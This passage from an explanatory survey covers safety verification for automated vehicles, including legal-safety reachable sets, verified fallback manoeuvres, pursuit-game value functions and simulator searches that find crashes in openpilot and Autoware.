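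- stay below the speed limit multiplied by a tolerance factor;
- do not reverse or leave the road;
- change lanes only into a lane with the same direction of travel;
- keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it.

Pedestrians stay off the road except at crossings, but one walking towards the road may cross it roughly at right angles, and one walking alongside it may step onto a narrow strip at its edge.

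These rules limit where the oncoming car can go. If the speed limit is 20 m/s with a tolerance of 20%, the car can speed up only to 24 m/s, so after 2 seconds it will have travelled between 24 and 47 m. It must also stay in its own lane. The region its centre can reach shrinks from about 800 m² to less than 90 m², and the ego vehicle can drive past.

The safety claim becomes weaker in return. Pek and colleagues call it *legal safety*: the ego vehicle never collides with anyone whose behaviour is legal. In symbols,

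occ(x(t)) ∩ (L(t) ∪ Q) = ∅ for all t ≥ 0

where occ(x(t)) is the area the ego vehicle covers, L(t) is the area that other road users could cover while obeying traffic rules, and Q is the area outside the road. If a developer leaves a rule out of the software, the predicted area is larger than L(t), so the vehicle is more cautious and the proof stays valid. A rule that wrongly excludes a legal manoeuvre would invalidate the proof.

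When the software applies the rules also matters. Suppose a car may not overtake the truck in front of it. If the software removes the opposite lane only after computing the reachable region, the region still includes the space in front of the truck, which the car could reach only by using that lane. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a method that keeps only behaviour that is legal throughout. In a scene with a no-passing sign, this method gave a smaller region than removing illegal areas afterwards, and the region still contained every legal manoeuvre.

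Legal safety does not cover the adversary beside the crash barrier, because swerving into a neighbouring car is illegal. The software of Pek and colleagues monitors for violations and adds them to its prediction, but this may happen too late. Suppose it detects the swerve when the adversary crosses the line midway between the two cars. An adversary accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² reaches that line after 1.4 seconds, which leaves 0.6 seconds before contact. In that time, full braking sets the ego vehicle back by only 1 m, but it needs 5 m to get clear. Even an adversary that swerves at constant speed therefore causes a collision, although the ego vehicle could have escaped by braking immediately.

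Koschi's method also accounts for road users that the sensors cannot see. It places imaginary vehicles and pedestrians wherever real ones could be hidden at the edge of the sensors' view, and predicts their movements along with those of visible road users.

A region can also be so small that it excludes ordinary driving. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested a safety monitor on one-tenth-scale model racing cars. The monitor computes the reachable set of the ego car but assumes that an opponent keeps its speed and direction over a short horizon. In the 20 m/s example, that assumption would reduce the region after 2 seconds to a single point 40 m ahead, plus the size of the car. The guarantee therefore does not cover an opponent that brakes or steers.

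### A verified fallback for every plan

Legal regions also grow with time, so a comfortable plan for the next several seconds will often run into one. The vehicle would hardly move if it had to prove the whole plan safe. Pek and colleagues instead verify only the first part of the plan and add an emergency manoeuvre to it. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Predict the regions that other road users could legally occupy.
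2. Check that the first part of the intended plan avoids them.
3. Find a fallback that starts where this part ends, avoids the regions and brings the vehicle to a standstill in a safe place, such as the rightmost lane well away from a junction.
4. If steps 2 and 3 succeed in time, drive the first part of the new plan. Otherwise, continue with the last verified plan, including its fallback.

Safety follows by induction. The vehicle starts in a safe state, such as parked. In each cycle it either adopts a new plan with a verified fallback or continues with an old one, which also ends in a safe state.

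The old fallback remains valid because, provided that others obey the rules, new observations can only shrink the regions. In the 20 m/s example, the first prediction for 2 seconds ahead runs from 24 to 56 m. A new prediction for the same moment, made 1 second later, lies within that range. It runs from 36 to 44 m if the adversary has held its speed, and from 24 to 32 m if it has braked fully.

A fallback that brakes gently takes longer to stop the car, so the verifier must predict other road users' movements further ahead and rejects more plans. A car travelling at 14 m/s needs 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². An adversary that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction could be 49 m from where it would have been at constant velocity after 3.5 seconds, and 196 m after 7. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) chose 4 m/s²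 as a compromise between braking gently and rejecting fewer plans.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff delay the fallback until the last moment at which it is sure to work. That moment depends on whether the vehicle brakes or swerves. They allow 0.3 seconds to react, 4 m/s² for braking and 8 m/s² for moving sideways. At 12.5 m/s, stopping before a stationary obstacle takes 23.3 m. By their formula, moving 3.5 m into the next lane takes only 15.4 m, but the car would still be moving sideways at 7.5 m/s when it got there. Moving over and straightening up takes 20.3 m. Because the formula leaves out straightening up, the planner must find a complete path before it accepts the fallback.

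Koschi calculates when it is too late for any fallback by taking the ego vehicle's own reachable set and removing all positions that overlap with the other road users' regions. If no positions are left, no fixed plan avoids all those regions, which proves that it is too late. Any remaining positions do not prove that an escape exists, because over-approximation makes the result optimistic here, and the set may include positions the ego vehicle cannot reach. In three simulated scenes, the calculated deadline was 0.1 to 0.2 seconds later than the last evasive path Koschi could find.

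Other planners use similar arrangements. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a manoeuvre to also supply a fallback, and *SanDRA* computes fallbacks alongside its language model's decisions.

### Tests in recorded traffic and on a test track

Pek and colleagues recorded traffic from a BMW 7 Series and ran their verifier on the recordings. Each cycle lasted 0.6 seconds, and the computation took 177 milliseconds on average.

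In one scene, the ego vehicle had to turn left across the path of a cyclist and oncoming cars. For the first 2.4 seconds it followed its intended plan. The verifier then found that an oncoming car might reach the junction before the cyclist had definitely passed, so the ego vehicle switched to its fallback and stopped before the junction. At 5.4 seconds the cyclist had gone by, a new plan passed the check, and the ego vehicle completed the turn.

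In another scene, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The plans in cycles 2, 3 and 4 all failed the check, so the ego vehicle slowed down using the fallback from cycle 1. This worked only because the researchers had expected this pedestrian to jaywalk and relaxed the rule against it for him.

They repeated both scenes with two other planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The verifier kept even that planner from colliding, although the vehicle braked at up to 6 m/s² before the junction. In the pedestrian scene, this planner averaged 6.36 m/s despite repeated interventions, compared with 6.09 m/s for the original planner.

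The people in the recordings could not react to the ego vehicle's simulated movements, and nobody was trying to hit it. The scenes therefore show that a vehicle can make progress under these rules, but the evidence of safety against a worst-case lawful driver comes from the proof. The proof also has a gap, because it checks the ego vehicle's position only at discrete instants. Pek and colleagues refer to a separate method to account for motion between those instants and errors in following the plan.

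Pek and Althoff tested the fallbacks on a real car in 127 drives, with foam dummies and simulated road users as obstacles. The car avoided a collision every time. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave, and the fallback stopped the car just short of a dummy vehicle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder with a lateral acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s².

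To find out how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded four commuter drives along a 17 km route near Munich. A person drove, and the software later treated the driver's inputs as the intended plan. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each failure:

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Intervention justified |
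|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Numerical failure in the fallback planner | 14 | no |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

More than half of the failures were false alarms. The largest group should disappear once the prediction includes right-of-way rules, and an automated planner that keeps its distance would avoid most of the first group. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Passengers may barely notice that, but it could cause a rear-end collision if another vehicle is following too closely. When the ego vehicle stays in its lane, the fallback planner ignores vehicles behind it because the law requires them to keep a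 safe distance, so such a collision would not invalidate the proof.

### Permission to stop anywhere

Legal safety limits what the adversary may do, whereas *not-at-fault planning*, published by Vaskov and colleagues in 2019, changes what counts as a hazard. According to Koschi, the ego vehicle must avoid every collision while it is moving but may be stationary anywhere. Pek and colleagues write that each plan has a moving phase, a braking phase and a stopped phase, and that the planner proves the plan collision-free against a given prediction.

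With this hazard, the ego vehicle can sometimes meet its requirement even against an adversary that ignores the law. Suppose the unrestricted oncoming car starts 110 m away instead of 80 m. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 2.5 seconds, before the oncoming car can reach it. The oncoming car can still hit it a moment later, but the claim holds because the ego vehicle is already stationary.

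The method does not specify how others behave, so its guarantee is only as good as the prediction supplied to it. It also allows the vehicle to stop in the middle of a junction. Pek and colleagues require the fallback to end in a designated safe area, which rules out such a stop but makes a valid fallback harder to find.

### Checking the decision software in advance

Online verification checks each plan just before the vehicle drives it, so it does not rely on the planner being correct. Developers can also use reachable sets to look for faults in the planner before the vehicle drives at all.

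Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, do this for vehicles including cars and construction machines. They use Uppaal Stratego, a *model checker*, which is a program that explores every state a model can reach. A real vehicle never follows its planned path exactly, but for suitable controllers there is a proven limit on how far it can stray. Gu and colleagues draw a safe zone of that width around the path. If no obstacle enters the zone, the vehicle cannot hit one, so the model checker needs to track only the simpler planned path, in discrete time steps. They prove that this simplification preserves the two properties they check: the vehicle never collides, and it eventually reaches its destination.

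Moving obstacles may start anywhere and change their motion in any way within set ranges. The model checker calls the actual collision-avoidance code at each step, so the method checks a fixed program. Gu and colleagues applied it to a published algorithm based on *dipole flow fields*, which steers vehicles around moving obstacles somewhat as if they were magnets. They found bugs in the algorithm and proved that an improved version was free of them. Several obstacles or wide ranges can produce too many states to explore, in which case they split the problem into phases.

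*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library that makes such checks easier to set up. The user writes each vehicle's decision rules as ordinary code, and the library computes reachable sets for all the vehicles together. If the sets allow more than one decision, it follows every branch. In one example, two drones fly along stacked tracks and change track when they get too close. The library found four possible combinations of moves and showed that three were safe. In the fourth, one drone moved down to avoid the other and broke the safety requirement.

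The number of mode combinations can grow quickly. Seven vehicles with three modes each, such as "cruise", "switch left" and "switch right", have 3⁷ = 2,187 joint modes. Verse explores only those that the vehicles can reach. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) report that it verified a scenario with 7 agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on a standard laptop. On scenarios with many agents, Verse was about ten times as fast as JuliaReach, another reachability tool, but it computed looser sets, which make false alarms more likely.

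The strength of a Verse result depends on how the user models motion. The 2023 version treated the simulator as a black box and estimated the reachable sets from sample runs, so its guarantees were statistical. The other vehicles follow decision rules that the user writes, and Verse cannot explore a swerve that those rules don't allow. To represent an adversary, the user therefore has to include every dangerous choice in the rules.

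## Can a vehicle that reacts as well as possible always escape?

A verifier that uses forward reachable sets needs a single plan that works whatever the adversary does, so it rejects any situation in which the right move depends on what the adversary does next. A vehicle that watches the adversary and responds can escape some of these situations. Finding out which ones means solving a pursuit game, in which one player tries to catch another. Rufus Isaacs studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) models an encounter between two cars as a pursuit game, with the human driver as the pursuer and the automated car as the evader.

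### A value for every state

Whether two cars collide depends on their relative positions, so the state x describes the adversary as seen from the ego vehicle. It consists of the adversary's distance ahead and to the side, its relative heading, and both cars' speeds. Let l(x) be the clearance between the cars, which is zero or negative if they touch. The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest clearance that occurs between time t and the end of the horizon, T, if both sides play as well as possible.

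If V is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid contact whatever the adversary does. If V is zero or negative, the adversary can force contact. The states with V ≤ 0 make up the *backward reachable set*, which a computer finds by starting from collisions and working back to the states that lead to them. The value function satisfies the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*:

min { ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d [∇V · f(x, u, d)], l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

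- f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes when the ego vehicle takes action u and the adversary takes action d.
- ∇V contains the slopes of V, such as how much the value falls for each extra metre per second of closing speed. The product ∇V · f is therefore the rate at which the value changes as the cars move.
- max_u min_d means that the ego vehicle makes this rate as high as it can, knowing that the adversary will answer with whatever makes it as low as possible.
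- ∂V/∂t is the change in value, for a fixed state, as less of the horizon remains. Under perfect play the smallest clearance to come stays the same as the encounter unfolds, so the two rates add up to zero.
- l(x) − V keeps the value from exceeding the present clearance. Without this term, two cars that had driven through each other and out the other side would count as safe.
- V(x, T) = l(x) means that when no time is left, the value is simply the present clearance. The computer starts here and steps backwards.

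The order of "max" and "min" determines which player sees the other's current action before choosing its own. In the order used here, the adversary sees the ego vehicle's action, as in the reacting-adversary question. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) also gives the adversary this advantage. Li and colleagues reverse the order, so the ego vehicle responds to the adversary. The order makes no difference in either paper's model, because the two players' actions appear in separate terms of f, so neither player's best choice depends on the other's action.

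### Two cars side by side

Suppose the ego vehicle and an adversary are two cars driving level with each other, 1.5 m apart, and each can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s². The ego vehicle has open space on its other side. The state consists of the gap g and the closing speed w. The gap shrinks at rate w, and w changes at rate d − u, where d is the adversary's acceleration towards the ego vehicle and u is the ego vehicle's acceleration away from the adversary.

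A higher closing speed never helps the ego vehicle, so the adversary's best choice is d = 4 and the ego vehicle's is u = 4. These cancel, the closing speed stays as it was, and the equation has a simple solution:

V = g if w ≤ 0, and V = g − w(T − t) if w > 0

The cars start with w = 0, so V is 1.5 m and the gap never closes. If they were already closing at 1 m/s, they would touch after 1.5 seconds. A vehicle that had to fix its plan in advance could guarantee safety over a long horizon only by swerving away at full acceleration from the start, even if its neighbour never moved. A vehicle that reacts can stay in its lane until the neighbour moves.

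The result depends heavily on the two cars having equal limits. If the ego vehicle could accelerate at 5 m/s² instead of 4, it could cancel a closing speed of 1 m/s within half a metre. If the adversary could instead accelerate 1 m/s² harder than the ego vehicle, it would close the gap in 1.7 seconds, starting with no closing speed, and no sideways move by the ego vehicle could prevent it. Leung and colleagues gave both cars in their model the same power, steering and friction limits so that the unsafe set would stop growing as the horizon lengthened. They call this a strong assumption, since real cars have different engines.

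### What half a second costs

The ego vehicle in the game responds at once. Suppose it instead starts to swerve 0.5 seconds after the adversary. By then the adversary has moved 0.5 m and is closing at 2 m/s. Even if the ego vehicle matches the adversary's acceleration, the closing speed stays at 2 m/s, so the remaining 1 m closes in another 0.5 seconds. The cars touch 1 second after the adversary started. For an initial gap g, a delay τ and a sideways acceleration a, the time to contact is g/(aτ) + τ/2.

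| Ego vehicle's delay | Time to contact | Distance the adversary has moved sideways |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | – |
| 0.1 s | 3.8 s | 29 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.0 s | 7.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 2 m |

An ego vehicle that reacts with any delay eventually loses, but no ordinary road is wide enough for the 29 m chase. With a half-second delay, the chase ends within the width of a lane. To survive, the ego vehicle would have to cancel 2 m/s of closing speed within 1 m, which takes an acceleration of 6 m/s², 2 m/s² more than the adversary has. A wider gap only delays the collision, and a 3.5 m gap would last 2 seconds. Letting the adversary see the ego vehicle's current action therefore adds very little caution compared with how much is lost by leaving out the ego vehicle's own reaction time.

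A *shield* is one way to include the delay in the game. It is a program that checks each action the driving software requests and replaces any that could lead to a state with no escape. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes shields for a vehicle whose information is up to δ time steps old. Such a shield has a record of the last observed state and the actions it has sent to the car since then, but not of what anyone else has done since, so it computes every state the car could be in now. When it has to correct the driving software, it chooses the action with the best average score over those states. The score can measure how robustly a state keeps clear of danger.

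In the side-by-side example, a neighbouring car that appeared to be driving straight half a second ago may already be half a metre closer and approaching at 2 m/s. The shield has to allow for this before it detects any sideways movement, so it must either keep a wider gap or start moving away from a car that may still be driving straight.

The study tested its shields in the CARLA driving simulator, using a more reckless version of the simulator's standard driver. The game required discrete steps, but the simulated cars moved continuously, so the model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking as a safety margin. Cano Córdoba's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, presents resilience to delay as a condition for using shields outside the laboratory. The obstacle is computation, because the shield must prepare for every possible sequence of pending actions. With five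 possible actions and steps of 0.1 seconds, a half-second delay gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences for each observed state.

### A real car against a virtual opponent

Leung and colleagues tested a game solution on a full-size research car with electronic steering, throttle and brakes. In the main trials, its opponent was a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, so nobody could get hurt and the test car knew exactly where its opponent was. The two cars had to swap lanes at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) while the person swerved blindly towards the test car. Further trials used a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car as the opponent, with a mast that made it visible to the laser sensors, at an average speed of 4 m/s. They left tests with two full-size cars for future work.

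The trials compared three controllers. The first followed the planned path and hardly reacted to the swerve. The second switched to the best possible escape whenever the value function fell to a small margin above zero. It was the safest by that measure, but it braked hard and swerved well outside the lane. The third, the researchers' own design, restricts the planner's choices only near that margin. It was almost as safe as the second and drove much more smoothly. In a simulation, a more conventional controller, which assumed that the other car would hold its speed and heading, collided when that car curved into its path.

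In theory, neither of the controllers that used the value function should ever have let the value fall below zero. It fell below zero in every case, both on the test track and in simulation. In one case it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. The value is a clearance in metres, so −0.3 means a perfect opponent could have made the cars overlap by 30 cm. The person with the joystick did not play perfectly, and the test car escaped.

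Leung and colleagues trace the problem to the model. In the model, the test car could turn its front wheels instantly, but the real car takes about 2 seconds to move them from one end of their range to the other. The computed escapes were therefore quicker than any the car could perform, much as if the car had an unmodelled reaction delay. The model also allowed the human's car to change the curvature of its path instantly, which no car can do. This made the controller too cautious, and the human could make the test car swerve just by driving slightly off-centre in the neighbouring lane.

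A larger margin would not have fixed this. The steering might have had time to catch up if the controller had stepped in at values above 0.5, but the value is roughly 0.5 when the two cars are driving normally side by side. With that margin, the test car could never have changed lanes, even next to a helpful driver.

The trials also showed that a game is the wrong tool for avoiding a wall, because a wall makes no choices that the car needs to wait for. In simulations with a virtual wall along the road, a controller that handled the wall through a value function did not respond to it until the last moment, then braked almost to a standstill. When the path-following software accounted for the wall in advance, the car steered back smoothly.

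### A driver who is dangerous for a second or two

In these games the adversary stays hostile throughout, but a distracted driver usually starts paying attention again. In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020), the ego vehicle plans as though other drivers will be hostile for a limited time and cooperative afterwards. Each player sees the current state but not the others' current actions. In the paper's example of an oncoming car on a two-lane road, the ego vehicle's plan becomes more evasive as the assumed period of hostility increases from 0 to 2.5 to 5 seconds.

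*Back to the Future* (Anthony, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) models a more dangerous oncoming driver, who does everything possible until a set time to hit the ego vehicle or force it off the road. After that time, the ego vehicle controls both cars, which is equivalent to full cooperation from the other driver. In simulation, the ego vehicle avoids a collision if the hostile phase lasts 1 second but not if it lasts 2. The collision can happen after the hostile phase ends, because 2 seconds is long enough for the adversary to create a situation in which even full cooperation cannot prevent it.

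These results are weaker than a solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The solver starts from one pair of paths and improves them step by step, so it can miss escapes or better attacks that differ greatly from that pair. In a separate test with a single vehicle and fixed obstacles, it found a safe way to the target from 88 of 100 random starting points. A simpler version of the method succeeded from 93 of the same 100, so a safe path existed in at least five of the cases where the solver failed. In the 2-second case, "unavoidable" therefore means only that the solver found no escape, and one may still exist.

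### More variables than a grid can hold

No simple formula solves the full equation for realistic cars, so a computer stores V as a table with one entry for each combination of values. Leung and colleagues used seven state variables, with 13 grid values for each of the two relative positions and 9 for each of the other five. The table had about ten million entries and took 70 hours to fill on an eight-core processor, yet neighbouring grid points were still 2.5 m apart along the road and 0.8 m apart across it. Correcting the two faults in the model would require two more variables. With nine values each, they would make the table 81 times larger, and the calculation would take nearly eight months at the same speed.

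Other cars add variables even faster. A simple model of two cars needs five variables (two for relative position and one each for relative heading and the two speeds), and every further car adds four. At ten values per variable, a grid for two cars needs a hundred thousand entries, one for three cars needs a billion, and one for four cars needs ten trillion. Teoh and colleagues say that grids are practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables.

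Even a five-variable table takes hours to compute, so a car cannot recompute it whenever its prediction of another driver's behavior changes. Li and colleagues therefore computed several tables in advance. They sorted recorded driving into six modes, such as "left turn" and "deceleration", and computed an unsafe set for each using only the accelerations and turn rates recorded in that mode. A seventh table covers everything the other car can physically do. While driving, the ego vehicle predicts the other car's path, identifies its mode and looks up the matching table. The smaller unsafe sets generally led to fewer detours. In one roundabout case, the average deviation from the planned path was 2.95 m with prediction and 4.70 m without.

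In return, the guarantee becomes a probability. It is the probability that the predicted path is right multiplied by the probability that the mode is right, so 90% for each gives only 81%. The simulated driver always followed the prediction exactly, so the tests never included a wrong prediction. An attacker could cause one by starting a left turn and then swinging right.

Another approach replaces the table with a neural network. The best-known method, DeepReach, picks states at random, measures how far the network's V is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The computation no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of variables. MADR, a method by Teoh and colleagues, adds simulated games to the training. From each sampled state, one player tries many sequences of actions against an opponent that follows the network's current estimate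 of best play, and the network learns from the best result. The players then swap roles. Teoh and colleagues used MADR to train a network for a 20-variable game between two drones in 5.4 hours.

The accuracy test was a six-variable pursuit between two simulated ground robots, which is just small enough to solve on a grid. The comparison included ISAACS, which trains both players by reinforcement learning. The table's last column shows how often the grid's pursuer caught each evader from 100 starting points that the grid marked as narrowly safe.

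| Source of the value function | Share of states marked unsafe | Captures from 100 narrowly safe starts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 10 |
| MADR | 7.82% | 17 |
| DeepReach alone | 4.60% | 71 |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 60 |

DeepReach on its own marked at least 39% of the truly unsafe states as safe, which is a dangerous error. MADR's unsafe set was slightly too large, so it was cautious overall. However, only the comparison with the grid revealed these errors, and neural networks are meant for problems where no grid is available. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal guarantees to future work. Without them, a network's "safe" label is an estimate and cannot replace a proof. The grid is approximate too, as the ten captures in the first row show, so a state whose value is only just above zero may not be safe.

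*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still used a grid, computing a five-variable table with about 41 million entries in 3 hours, for a horizon of 1 second. The planner uses the table first to steer its search towards safe paths and then to correct the chosen action. The paper suggests learning the values during driving as later research. The planner was tested on a U-turn across the path of two other cars in a simulated quarter-scale intersection. Each of those cars was randomly chosen to be cooperative, oblivious or adversarial. All 100 trials succeeded without a collision, but the adversarial cars only accelerated as hard as they could to claim the right of way and did not make the best possible attack. Each planning step took 0.78 seconds on average, which would be a serious reaction delay on a real road.

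### A second adversary

Yang and colleagues keep the table small by considering one other car at a time. Their software looks up a separate safety requirement for each car and searches for an action that meets all of them. Such an action may not exist, because a vehicle that can escape either of two cars alone may be unable to escape both at once. In that case, the software chooses the action that violates the requirements as little as possible.

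Suppose three cars travel in one lane at 20 m/s, with no free lane beside them. The ego vehicle is in the middle, 15 m behind the lead car and 5 m ahead of a follower. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower holds its speed. The ego vehicle could avoid the lead car alone by braking just as hard, or the follower alone by holding its speed. With both present, and ignoring the lengths of the cars, the distance between the lead car and the follower is 20 − 4t² metres after t seconds. That distance reaches zero after 2.24 seconds, so the ego vehicle between them cannot avoid a collision.

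| Ego vehicle's response | First collision | Difference in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² at once | Follower hits it after 1.1 s | 8.9 m/s |
| Holds its speed | It hits the lead car after 1.9 s | 15.5 m/s |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | Both at once, after 2.2 s | 4.5 m/s behind, 13.4 m/s in front |

For the first 0.75 seconds the ego vehicle can hold its speed, and each pairwise table still shows an escape. After that, it must brake fully to avoid the lead car, but any braking would cause a collision with the follower. The two drivers need not be working together, since the lead driver may be braking for an animal while the follower reads a message.

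*Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahati, Gibson and Bayen, 2021) solves this kind of game for three cars in a lane. With only a lead car, some starting states were safe for the ego vehicle. Adding a second adversary behind it left no safe starting states, even though the ego vehicle could accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s² and the other two cars only at up to 1.5 m/s².

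The equations of motion show that the ego vehicle's advantage is useless, because its acceleration lengthens one gap exactly as fast as it shortens the other. It therefore has no effect on the distance between the lead car and the follower. If the lead car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the follower accelerates at 1.5 m/s², they close a 100 m gap in 8.2 seconds. A larger gap only postpones the collision. No improvement in sensors, software or brakes would change this, which is the simplest reason no vehicle can be absolutely safe among unrestricted road users. A crash barrier can take the place of the second adversary, as it did for the car with a swerving neighbour.

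Bahati and colleagues recovered a safe set by requiring the follower to obey a standard model of how people follow other cars, rather than letting it choose any acceleration. The adversary could choose only the reaction time in that model. The guarantee therefore depends on the driver behind responding to what is in front. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will sometimes fail to describe real drivers. For example, it would not describe a driver who is not looking at the road.

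Leung and colleagues also concede that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic. They suggest making the value function useful inside the unsafe set too, by having it measure how bad a collision would be instead of only how far the cars overlap. The ego vehicle could then choose a slow impact or a glancing blow. In the three-car example, it would probably brake at once, because that makes the first impact mildest.

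### If every car follows the rules

A lane full of cars can be completely free of collisions if every car follows RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued this on paper. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, corrected and generalized the argument and checked it in the theorem prover Isabelle.

Their model treats each car as a process that repeatedly reads the positions and speeds of all the cars and then chooses any acceleration its driving rules allow. A separate process sets the time between readings, which can be any interval, however short, that is well below the reaction time. The proof covers all of these intervals and accelerations, so it also rules out collisions between readings.

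The theorem assumes that sensors are perfect, cars carry out a chosen acceleration exactly, no car mistakes one kind of road user for another, everyone stays in their lane, and all cars follow the same driving strategy. The last assumption rules out adversarial cars, because a car may still brake suddenly, but only within the limits that the car behind has allowed for, and the car behind always responds as it should.

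The three cars in the lane show how the proof works and where it fails. Suppose all three react instantly and can brake at 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, each needs 25 m to stop. Measured from the ego vehicle's starting position, the follower would stop at 20 m, the ego vehicle at 25 m and the lead car at 40 m. As in Strauss and Mitsch's proof, the invariant is that the stopping positions stay in order. When the lead car brakes, the ego vehicle and the follower preserve this order by braking too, and all three stop with their original gaps of 15 m and 5 m. Each driver only has to maintain the gap in front, so the conflict that trapped the ego vehicle never arises.

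If one car ignores the rules, only one step of the safety argument fails, the step in which the rear car of a pair responds. If the follower holds its speed, its stopping position moves forward at 20 m/s and passes the braking ego vehicle's after a quarter of a second. From then on, the ego vehicle can avoid being hit only by braking later and using up the 15 m in front. This works if the follower starts to brake less than 1 second late. After 1 second, the follower's stopping position has reached the lead car's, and the ego vehicle has nowhere to stop without a collision.

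## What have automated searches found in existing driving software?

The proof that a lane of rule-following cars cannot collide assumes perfect sensors and cars that carry out every command exactly, and real driving software has neither. It turns camera images and laser scans into a list of nearby objects, predicts where they will go, plans a path and controls the car, often using neural networks. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) calls model-based proof "virtually impossible" for complete systems of this kind, because the systems and their surroundings are too complex to model and the neural networks are black boxes. Researchers therefore mostly run the actual program in a simulator and use falsification.

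### How a search works

A search needs a requirement that a computer can check, a score for how close each run came to violating it, limits on the adversary, and an optimizer that uses past scores to choose the next run. For a car following another, the requirement might be that the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) always stays above a threshold.

Suppose the time-to-collision threshold is 3.5 seconds, which allows 1 second to react and 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s at 8 m/s². If the gap is 30 m and the cars are closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 6 seconds and the score is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. A run's score is the lowest value reached during the run, and a negative score is a violation. A run that scores 0.5 came closer to a violation than one that scores 2.5, so the optimizer tries variations of the lower-scoring run.

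A violation is not always a crash. With a gap of 15 m and the same closing speed, the score is −0.5, yet a car that reacts after 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs less than 7 m of that gap to match the speed of the car ahead. The meaning of a violation count therefore depends on the requirement being tested.

### Crashes caused by lawful driving

The clearest evidence in 2023 that an adversary can cause crashes without breaking the law came from Acero, a search tool described in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen et al., 2023). Acero controls one car near the ego vehicle. That car must obey signals and signs, drive on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance when following and changing lanes, and hit nobody. It may not brake and accelerate at the same time, or use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. These seven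 constraints restrict the car far more than physics does. When Song and colleagues switched them off in extra tests, Acero produced 51 direct crashes between the adversary and the ego vehicle, which it normally rejects.

Researchers tested two open-source programs in the CARLA simulator: openpilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and Autoware, which is designed to drive by itself. They ran 1,000 tests for each of seven safety requirements based on American government standards.

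| Requirement | Software | Violations | Ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 101 | 10 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 118 | 118 |
| Keep out of restricted areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 14 | 14 |
| Respond to cars that cut in | Autoware | 57 | 57 |
| Respond to encroaching oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 22 | 22 |
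| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 29 | 29 |

Acero found 219 successful attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware. In 73.3% of them, the ego vehicle hit another vehicle, a person or an object. The rest, all on openpilot, caused lane departures without a collision.

Many of the attacks were variations on the same failure. Song and colleagues sorted them into 28 groups by the shape of the adversary's path and examined the driving logs for causes. In 13 groups, the adversary blocked the ego vehicle's view of something until it was too late. One openpilot failure occurred on a bend because the software keeps only a short history of camera images and could no longer see the curve. A human driver would probably have remembered the curve. More cameras or other sensors might prevent some of these failures.

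Ten groups involved errors in recognizing, tracking or predicting other road users. In one case, Autoware correctly identified both the adversary and a parked police car, but assigned the adversary's predicted path to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would move away, and drove into it. The remaining five groups, all in Autoware, were planning errors. Some came from a setting whose default value of zero switched off a step that slows the car for obstacles. When Song and colleagues changed the value to 3 and replayed the same attack, the car avoided the crash, but this doesn't show that a different attack would also fail.

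Most of the attacks were fragile. Song and colleagues replayed one from each group with random errors of up to 5% in the adversary's steering, throttle and braking, and only about a quarter of the replays succeeded. Changing the weather also stopped most of them. This fragility makes the attacks harder to carry out, but it also weakens the evidence that they would work on real cars. If errors of up to 5% can prevent a crash, small differences between simulated and real tyres and brakes might too. The simulated cars also had no automatic emergency braking, which would have prevented some of the collisions.

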